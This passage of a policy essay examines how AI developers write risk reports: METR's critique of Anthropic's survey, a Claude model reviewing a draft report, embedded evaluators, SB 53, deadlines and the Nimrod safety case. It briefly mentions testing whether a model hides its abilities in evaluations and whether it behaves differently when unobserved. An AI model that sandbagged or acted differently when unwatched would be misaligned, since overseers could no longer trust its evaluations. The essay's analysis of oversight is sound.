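METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Ruling out full automation of research did not rule out the danger that AI could greatly accelerate it, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use gave little sign that Opus 4.6 could do such work. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

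METR wrote one review of the original report and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was going to explain that one employee hadn't answered the question, and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These changes would make the report more accurate but leave its main evidence just as weak. METR advised readers to use its review of the original version. That review keeps the mistakes on record even after Anthropic corrects the report.

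The more valuable changes would have to be made in the next survey. METR recommended asking more people, using neutral wording and offering an answer such as "below 1 percent". The conclusion about Opus 4.6 was probably right, but a company that reused the survey for a much stronger model could get the same reassuring result even if that result was wrong.

### A review by a Claude model

For the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to look for anything the draft had misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. The Next Web reports that the model had access to Anthropic's internal Slack channels, documents and code, and produced its review in 24 minutes. The review began with an acknowledgement that a Claude model has a conflict of interest when assessing a report on Claude models.

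The review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. The company had also completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, although it could have published a less detailed account. The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the overall risk rating.

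Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. Mowshowitz similarly complains that in the report Anthropic sometimes concedes his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

Few human reviewers could search so much internal material so quickly, and an employee might hesitate to write down the details about the disagreement. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. The review is a useful extra check for omissions, but a poor substitute for an independent reader. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power to request an outside review, but it did not use that power for the August report.

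### Evaluators with company laptops

Anthropic soon gave outsiders much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that six METR staff would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

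Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are a considerable improvement on those in the spring, when Anthropic could veto METR's review of the Risk Report, although it did not veto or redact anything.

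Anthropic had more control over a report that METR published three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they relied on the redacted material.

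METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the withheld information could help competitors. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

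The public version of the August Risk Report acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence had some basis, but it was more definite than the private one. Outsiders could not have found this difference without access to the private text. Employees and the public therefore had different texts against which to judge the company's later decisions.

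OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set range of work. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who are both knowledgeable and independent are hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that review the company. He also worries that an unreasonable reviewer could damage the company, which would struggle to defend itself without revealing secrets. The right to comment on redactions helps more with reviewers who are too close to the company than with unreasonable ones, though a reviewer who wants to please the company can choose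 not to comment.

### False statements and protected complaints

California's SB 53 gives employees a legal reason to object to a misleading sentence. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

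That exemption probably protects a company that honestly overlooks a problem, as Anthropic appears to have done when its February report missed the contractor platforms. It protects the company much less once an employee has documented the problem. If an engineer writes "the filters are off for this group of users" in a comment on the draft, it becomes very risky for the company to publish the opposite. The same rule could make managers less keen to receive such comments in writing.

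SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may report it to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

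Critics of SB 53's whistleblower protection usually say it covers too few people. It applies to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and leaves out contractors. Tens of thousands of contractors used Anthropic's models without weapons filters, and some were well placed to notice that the filters were missing. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct, but a dangerous practice may be legal. SB 53 also leaves journalists and outside evaluators such as METR off the list of people to whom an employee can report.

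Anthropic's internal policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation fills part of this gap. The company updated it in February 2026 and published it in March. Anthropic says the new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy. The informal route is useful because an employee who notices that the company's practice differs from a report often won't know whether the difference is a breach, and may not want to accuse anyone. However, the Responsible Scaling Policy now requires less than it did before 2026, so fewer bad decisions are breaches.

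### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

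The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

If OpenAI's account is right, its employees can still challenge a safety report as long as they follow the rules on confidential information. Those rules also have a legitimate purpose, because a company that can't control its secrets will probably give evaluators less access. If the researchers are right, an employee can be dismissed for an ordinary part of working with an evaluator. Other employees would then have good reason to tell METR only what a manager had already approved, and METR would be much less likely to find a false statement in a report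 by interviewing them.

Employees who don't know which account is true may become more cautious anyway. An engineer who sees an error in a draft can still mention it to the author at little risk, but may hesitate to explain it to an evaluator if that means sharing confidential details. Clear written permission would help. Anthropic told its employees to treat METR's team like colleagues, which leaves them less to guess about, though they may become unsure again if one of them tells METR something the company wanted kept private.

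## When the report is due: deadlines, calendars and staff time

An employee who spots an error in a draft needs time as well as permission to act on it. If a safeguard turns out not to work, the company can repair the safeguard when the report is due in six weeks, but if the report is due tomorrow, the quickest correction is to describe the safeguard more vaguely. The due date also affects whether people start using a model before anyone writes about its risks.

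### Releases, calendars and internal use

A report can fall due when a developer releases a model, at regular intervals, or when employees start using a model inside the company. Most of the rules combine these triggers.

| Rule | Release | Calendar | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Transparency report before or at release | Framework reviewed yearly | Summary of risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
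| New York and Illinois | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit in Illinois | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report before the model goes on the market | | Model Report describes the model's use in developing other models |
| Anthropic's policy | Analysis of any public model significantly more capable than those already analysed | Risk Report every three to six months | Analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier |

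Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a company can publish its California transparency report at the same time as it releases the model. Nobody outside the company therefore has to see the report before then. Reports on internal use are due every three months by default, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. According to DLA Piper (2025), a company must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

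Illinois will require both the framework and the reports due when a model is released starting January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The state laws do address the period before internal use. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. But this only obliges the company to have a procedure and follow it, so employees can start work with a new model before anyone has written a report on it.

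Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) deliberately separates Risk Reports from releases. Its 30-day limit for a risky internal model starts on the day the company decides the model is significantly riskier, which may be some time after employees began using it.

### The case against release deadlines

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, made the main argument for separating report deadlines from model releases in *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (August 27, 2025). AI companies are often in a great hurry to release models, and releases are already complicated. If a missing document can delay a release, everyone involved will press to finish the document on time, however poor it is. Safety researchers then drop their other work to complete it in a few days, which is an inefficient use of their time.

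Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from models companies use internally. By the release date, a model may have spent months writing the company's code, and someone could already have stolen the model. If a rule ties the report to release, even employees who know better may begin to act as if the danger starts when customers get access.

OpenAI and Google have both faced release pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier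 model.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares two other OpenAI models: GPT-4, which OpenAI used and tested internally for about six months, and GPT-5, which contractors safety-tested for three weeks. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three weeks are the time METR had with GPT-5 before its release. According to a footnote in the paper, OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

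Since January 2026, a three-week delay like Google's would probably break California law if the model were large enough to count as a frontier model. The law requires companies to publish on time but doesn't give testers more time. A company that used to publish a thorough model card three weeks after release could now comply by publishing a less thorough one on release day.

Attention has also shifted towards internal use, as Greenblatt wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, advised OpenAI in July to evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after".

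### What a calendar misses

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports or, as a second choice, reports due within, say, a month of each release. Quarterly reports could also cover unreleased models that are more than trivially better than the public ones and that employees have used for longer than a set time. Companies could wait a few months before disclosing some details, to avoid revealing their next product.

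The drawback, which Greenblatt admits, is that a report's evidence may concern an earlier model than the one creating the risk. If the company concludes in its March report that monitoring is good enough for the current model, it relies on that conclusion when a better model arrives in April. This is reasonable only if models improve fairly slowly and smoothly and the safeguards have some margin. Greenblatt suggests that the safeguards should be adequate for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six.

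That margin was tested almost immediately. Anthropic published its first Risk Report on February 24, 2026. According to METR's review, the section on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Delaney and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview became available inside the company the same day. Mowshowitz considers the jump between those two models equal to several ordinary releases. Anthropic had reviewed the new model for 24 hours before internal use, including checking whether it was hiding its abilities in tests. But it did not publish its analysis of the model's alignment risks until April 7, six weeks later.

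Greenblatt expected that reports would need to be more frequent if AI began to speed up AI research. METR's October assessment suggests that AI is doing so at Anthropic, so a quarterly schedule that was sensible in August 2025 may already be too slow.

The second Risk Report, published in August, had a similar lag. It described the company as of July 15, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and came out 30 days later, the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic had added this allowance only in July, so that authors could be thorough without adding very recent changes at short notice. Mowshowitz says a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

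The August report is also the best argument for reporting on a fixed schedule. It revealed Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, so a rule that required reports only at release would not have covered it.

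Calendars can cause a rush too. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to test often rather than test more comprehensively and improve their methods. Anthropic finished one round three days late and said the delay made it better, because the testers used the extra time to draw out more of the model's abilities. Greenblatt's quarterly reports need not include a full round of new tests, but a company that ran one for each report would probably have the same problem.

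Removing the release deadline does not guarantee a good report. METR found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, even though no model release depended on it. The report still had a launch date to meet, because Anthropic published it together with the rewritten policy. In August, Anthropic said that with more time it would have dealt more fully with two of the criticisms in Mythos 5's review.

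### Should an unfinished report stop a release?

Mowshowitz worries that Risk Reports, which are supposed to tell people about risk, appear on a different timeline from model releases, so a company can release a model whether or not the report is ready. Karnofsky considers the separate timing an advantage.

Experience with impact assessments supports Mowshowitz. American agencies took environmental statements seriously largely because a court could hold up a project until its statement was adequate. The same applies on a smaller scale inside a company. A product manager will answer questions for the report that afternoon if the launch can't go ahead without it, but will leave them until after the launch if the report is due at the end of the quarter. By then, any problem the answers reveal is much harder to fix.

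The American AI laws prohibit a developer from releasing a model without a report, but once the report is written, the developer may release the model whatever its findings. This kind of deadline puts pressure on staff to finish the report. An author who discovers a problem two days before launch would delay everyone by investigating it, and can satisfy the law by describing it briefly and moving on.

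It seems better to separate the quick checks from the long argument about how much risk remains. A company could refuse to release a model, or to give it to its own staff, until someone had checked a short list of facts, such as whether the filters were running on every platform and who would read the alerts. Those checks take hours or days, and an unsatisfactory answer is a good reason to wait. The long argument could be due on set dates, since a rushed version is of little use.

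Anthropic's current policy partly works this way. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases separately from the Risk Report. In each report, the company must also review any decisions to use a risky model internally that it has made since the last report, explain how it made them, and consider whether they still appear reasonable. The review can't undo a bad decision, but whoever makes the next decision will know that a colleague has to write about it.

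### The people who could have been fixing things

Drafting a report takes time from people who understand the safeguards, often the same people who would repair them. Karnofsky warned in February 2026 that policies like Anthropic's can hurt "safety-oriented people working within companies", who do much of the work the policies create and may have to neglect more important tasks. The warning was about all the duties in such policies, but it fits reports well.

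The reports are getting longer. The 2025 pilot came to roughly sixty pages, the first Risk Report to more than 100 and the second to 186. A second edition should take less work than a first, because the authors can reuse much of the text, but Mowshowitz found almost everything in the August report meaningfully new. Anthropic finished the pilot's main draft on August 20, and Bowman and colleagues published the report on October 28, so review and revision took another ten weeks.

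A report's page count is a poor guide to the hours it takes to write, and it also matters who does the work. A listed company can spread the testing of its financial controls across a large finance department, but an AI company may have only a handful of people who know how a given monitoring system works.

Suppose eight people understand a developer's monitoring well enough to write about it, and each spends four weeks of every quarter on the report, which is almost a third of their time. Those weeks are well spent if they learn from writing the first report that they had been improving the wrong filter. But if the fourth report describes the same filter in the same way, the company might have been safer had they spent the month working through a backlog of alerts.

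Hiring professional writers would save staff some of that time. A writer can interview the monitoring team for an hour and produce clear text, but the team then never has to work out why it believes its own system is adequate. Much of the benefit Karnofsky and Bowman described came from experts doing that work themselves.

Drafting with AI raises the same difficulty. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a tool that helps developers write the risk section of a model's documentation with less effort. It identified what such a report needs by working with 16 experienced AI developers, then tested the result with 50 developers considering a model for use in hiring. In another study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals used the reports to choose between two models. These studies tested how well the reports help people choose or defend a model, but not whether the company that built the model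 learned anything from writing a report.

A tool like this could still suggest a risk the team had never considered. But it can't discover that nobody reads the alerts unless it can search the company's records, as Mythos 5 did when it reviewed the August draft. With that access, AI could do much of the search for gaps and leave experts more time for repairs. The danger is that a model will also write a plausible paragraph about monitoring without input from staff, and a busy expert will approve it. If a company saves a month of drafting, it could use a week of that time to have people test the model's claims.

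### One standard for internal use

On April 27, 2026, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a way to reduce the duplication. Their guide describes one kind of internal-use report designed to satisfy California, New York and the EU Code together. The laws let companies decide most of what such a report contains, so the guide recommends more than the legal minimum.

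The report covers two dangers: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each, the company has to consider means, motive and opportunity. For a model, it would report whether the model could act without detection, how it behaved when it seemed to be unobserved, and what systems it could reach. The section on employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the defences could help a thief.

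A company would decide when to report by answering three questions:

1. Is the internal system riskier than anything the company has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. A bug fix or a single new tool doesn't count.
2. Has something undermined the last safety case? Greater means, motive or opportunity would do so, as would a serious unforeseen incident. The company then has 14 days to submit an update, which can be limited to the parts that changed if the rest still holds.
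3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company submits another, even if little has changed, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

The second question is the most useful idea in the guide, because a team can't tell whether its argument has failed unless it knows what the argument depends on. If the safety case for a coding model relies on the model having no access to the training data, an engineer about to grant that access has a reason to tell the safety team first, which a release date or quarterly deadline wouldn't provide.

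Under this standard, a regulator would probably have received a report on Mythos Preview by about March 10, four weeks before Anthropic published its own analysis. Employees would already have been using the model for two weeks, so the report would not have been a condition of internal use. Greenblatt opposes requiring a report before internal use, at least until AI research speeds up a great deal, because the rush would be even worse and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models.

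Fourteen days is far less than the six months the pilot took. It could be enough for a company that keeps its safety case up to date and only has to revise a few parts. Under the guide, companies can cite recent tests that are still valid, and are asked to report only on their riskiest internal system when several are similar. A company without a safety case would face the same rush that Greenblatt described, even though it would not be launching a product.

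The company also decides for itself whether its last safety case still holds, and it avoids two weeks of work if it decides that the case does. The quarterly report limits how long a wrong decision can go unexamined, but only if staff recheck the old argument before copying it.

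## Reports that leave the work unchanged

A team can copy last quarter's safety argument without rechecking it and still submit its report on time. The regulator receives a complete document, but nothing in the company has changed. This is **symbolic compliance**, which means producing the documents a rule requires without changing the underlying work. It can happen without anyone lying, because the team may sincerely believe that writing the report is the safety work.

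### Paperwork as proof of good conduct

Since the early 1980s, Britain and North America have added medical, environmental, technology and teaching audits to financial ones. Power's *The Audit Society* traced this growth to political demands for accountability and, in its subtitle, called the results "rituals of verification". A ritual can reassure people whether or not it detects problems. An inspector who can't judge a lesson can still check that the teacher filed a lesson plan, and a busy teacher may then put more effort into the plan than into the lesson.

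The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. As *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument, when a law is vague about what companies must do, they set up procedures and professional departments, such as human resources. Courts may then accept these as evidence of proper care even if the company treats people as it did before.

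After an AI accident, the developer could similarly show a court its safety framework, its committee's minutes and four years of reports. A judge would find it far easier to count these documents than to decide whether the company's filters were good enough.

The law professor Ari Waldman found this pattern in privacy law. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance products, and argues that people mistake training sessions, audits and paper trails for obeying the law. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) adds impact assessments to the list and quotes Waldman calling such measures "really just window dressing". In a later interview with the privacy scholar Solove, Waldman said technology companies were very good at turning a law about process into "check-box compliance".

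Many of the people doing this work are sincere. A review of Waldman's later book in the online law journal Jotwell describes well-trained privacy professionals whose employers limited their influence and redirected their work towards collecting data. A privacy officer without the backing that Nuala O'Connor Kelly had at the Department of Homeland Security can write an assessment as good as hers and still see the project go ahead unchanged.

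Research on AI companies suggests the same thing. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people working on responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found that companies kept no records of this work. More recent ones describe standard documents and staff whose job is to produce them, and at some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. But practitioners also said that shortages of time and staff could reduce documentation to a compliance task. Some had time to test systems for bias only superficially.

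Deng and colleagues can't say how often reports leave the work unchanged. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and some interviewees were describing what they feared documentation would become. Most of the research concerned older kinds of AI, and they recommend studying frontier developers specifically.

Power (2019) later gave a partial reply to the gloomier reading of the audit society in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, which argues that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting and may be value-enhancing". A procedure that a company adopts for show can also start to affect how the company works. A safety team that exists mainly to produce reports might gain some influence over the work, like the specialists American agencies hired to write environmental statements, if the company involves it in decisions.

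### The Nimrod safety case

People who write a safety case are especially likely to treat the work as a formality if they already believe the system is safe. The best-documented example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded during a routine mission over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. The aircraft, XV230, had entered service in 1969. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

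*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of Haddon-Cave's review, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed while the aircraft was refuelling in the air. The fuel then ignited on a duct carrying very hot air through the lower fuselage. The aircraft's makers had created this danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The bay where the fire began had no system for putting out fires.

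The Nimrod's safety case should have dealt with all this. It was prepared between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems had to identify the aircraft's hazards and assess each one, but it left 40 percent of them "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The hot duct, listed as Hazard H73, had both labels. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

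The ministry's team could have found this out by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision. When the team later judged the remaining hazards itself, it classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the participants signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

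Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case, though they were the people most likely to know where a Nimrod leaked. Very few people there knew the safety case existed. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the ministry completed the safety case four months later without recognising the danger.

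Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, so they will try to close the entry rather than prevent the fire. Heavy pressure to cut costs and repeated reorganisations also distracted the ministry's staff from safety.

By 2004, somebody drafting the Nimrod safety case had recorded and numbered the fatal hazard, though the case is usually cited as an example of a document that missed the danger. Drafting had exposed the gap, as it did for Sam Bowman's team at Anthropic, but three organisations in turn failed to act on it. An open entry in a safety report is useful only if someone has to resolve it and someone else checks how they did so.

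The Nimrod's thirty years without a fire showed only that this kind of accident was rare, and a few weeks of AI use can show much less. AI developers are also tempted to treat a record without accidents as evidence of safety. METR gave some weight to the weeks in which the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident, though unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, it also examined the technical arguments.

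Critics had noticed these faults in safety cases years earlier. Haddon-Cave quotes a safety consultant who told an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and had not checked whether staff were doing what the documents described. Another witness said that hiring outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable tools" when used properly. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. That judgement was made with hindsight, but it is believable because the hazard was already on the list. He recommended that the military write safety cases itself and give maintenance and operating staff a major part in them. He also proposed calling them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing danger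 instead of assuming safety.

### Findings that could stop the company

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. A safety case starts from the premise that the company has met a standard. A Risk Report is supposed to describe the current level of risk, whatever it is, and he thinks such a report is easier to write honestly.

The old policy set two higher danger levels, one for weapons and one for automated AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions that would slow the company almost as much.

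An employee assessing a new model therefore knew that finding dangerous abilities could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky thought such a finding would also do the public little good, because other developers would carry on. This was the background to the pressure he described to find that models lacked those abilities.

This kind of pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, and it can stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A conscientious assessor could defend either answer, and may not notice how much their consequences influence the choice.

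The staff survey that METR criticised fits Karnofsky's account. Anthropic published the results together with the new policy, so it must have surveyed its employees while the old policy was in force. But carelessness could explain a badly designed survey just as well.

Neither of Anthropic's changes to its risk ratings in August 2026 automatically stopped any work. Karnofsky's argument would predict this, though the result is weak evidence for the argument. By then Anthropic had already disclosed its cybersecurity incidents, so it would have struggled to defend an unchanged rating of the risk from misaligned models.

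Critics like Zvi Mowshowitz, who sees few real commitments in the new policy, could reply that a report without consequences also has less influence. An executive who can accept a higher risk rating and release the model anyway has less reason to reduce the risk. The company could candidly report a higher rating every six months and do nothing about it.

Karnofsky doesn't think the old threat ever made staff put safety targets above everything else. He expects that a company with little interest in safety would drop such a commitment once it became a burden. He is probably right, but the company would at least have to drop it in public, and employees and regulators could object. Karnofsky also accepts that the new policy doesn't force a company to write a good Risk Report, but he hopes that outsiders will compare reports and that companies will want theirs to look respectable beside a rival's.

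A higher rating could lead to a consequence smaller than a pause. Deng and colleagues suggest rules that make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Under such a rule, a higher rating might oblige the company to accept an outside review, or to fund a particular safeguard and report on it in the next edition. The assessor would have less to fear from giving an honest rating, and someone would still have to act on it.

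### What nobody tests or writes down

A company can avoid an awkward finding by not looking for it. California's transparency report summarises the assessments a company has made, so if nobody tested for a danger, there is nothing to summarise. The company's framework has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, which limits this somewhat, but the company chooses most of the tests. An employee who never runs a test can also truthfully write that the company knows of no problem.

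Older kinds of reporting have the same weakness. Companies have left flaws in their financial controls unreported, and some reported reductions in pollution happened only on paper. For AI, the nearest evidence comes from companies that sell systems to American state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of those governments, asks sellers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how they built and tested a system. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

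Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results. Most of those named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. Some sellers used the question to advertise, and one reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how often the reports are wrong.

Sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they withheld information partly because public-records laws could let a competitor see their answers. Others had built their product on another company's model and had no access to the information. A missing result could therefore mean that the seller withheld it, couldn't get it or never ran the test, and readers can't tell which from the FactSheet.

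Lawyers have a reason to discourage candid writing, since a plaintiff could use an engineer's note about a weak filter against the company. A cautious lawyer might suggest discussing the weakness by phone. The drafter would then not have to settle the point in writing, and whoever took over the filter next year would find no record of it. The incentive is real, but there is little direct evidence of how AI companies respond to it. The sellers mentioned legal risk, but Kuehnert and colleagues do not report lawyers giving such advice or companies skipping tests to avoid the results.

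Confidentiality removes some of the reasons for silence. A city's privacy specialist recalled that one seller gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". California exempts internal-use summaries from its public-records law, which may also help, though it probably does less to reassure a lawyer worried about a lawsuit. A company that avoids looking for broken safeguards also takes a considerable risk, because an attacker may find one first.

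Employees can evade a reporting rule even when their company takes it seriously. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about the records their organisations keep. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive, citing benefits such as better compliance and greater efficiency. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, and one described colleagues becoming more careful when recording customers' orders.

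Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One had seen people alter large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

Some of this resistance may come from how employers use the records. Forty-seven respondents said their organisations used them to monitor or improve staff performance, and one complained of an "Orwellian feeling". Tying a figure to performance reviews may make it harder to ignore, but it also gives staff a reason to distort it. If an AI company counted safety incidents against the engineers who reported them, the engineers would probably report fewer incidents for the next safety report.

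The survey has serious limits as evidence about AI safety reports. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and most had no more than five years' experience. Participants described their own workplaces, and nobody checked their answers. The survey covered records of every kind, including customer information and usage logs. The researchers don't identify any participant as working at a frontier developer, and probably few if any did. The results make it plausible that reporting improves some work and leads to some evasion, but the proportions could be very different at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

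### Telling a working report from an empty one

Outsiders can't usually watch a company write its report, but they can look for passages that would be hard to write without doing the work. Suppose a developer has discovered that the alerts from its pathogen filter go to a mailbox nobody reads. It could describe the problem in either of these ways:

| Sign | Working report | Empty report |
|---|---|---|
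| A problem admitted | "Nobody read the filter's alerts between March and June, so our last report overstated this protection." | "No safeguard is perfect, and we are always learning." |
| An owner named | "The head of safeguards is responsible for reviewing every alert within a day." | "Safety is a responsibility that all our teams share." |
| A repair dated | "Daily reviews began on June 12. We tested them on June 30 and missed two alerts out of 40." | "We are strengthening our monitoring." |

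An admission is more convincing if it changed one of the report's conclusions, as Anthropic's admission about its contractors did. Comparing successive editions often reveals more than reading any one of them. If the same problem appears in four reports with a new target date each time, nobody is using the report to manage the repair. If the problem disappears without explanation, the company may have fixed it or just stopped mentioning it. Readers should be able to trace each problem from the report in which the company admitted it to the one that describes the repair.

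A report's length is a poor guide to whether it changes the work. Haddon-Cave found that authors padded military safety cases partly to justify their invoices and partly to impress readers with the documents' bulk, or "thud factor", and that trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. A useful report makes it obvious which few failures would matter most. People who operate the safeguards should also help write it. An evaluator with access to the company could ask the engineer on duty whether the section on the filter is accurate. If the engineer had never seen that section, this would suggest that the report had little effect on the work.

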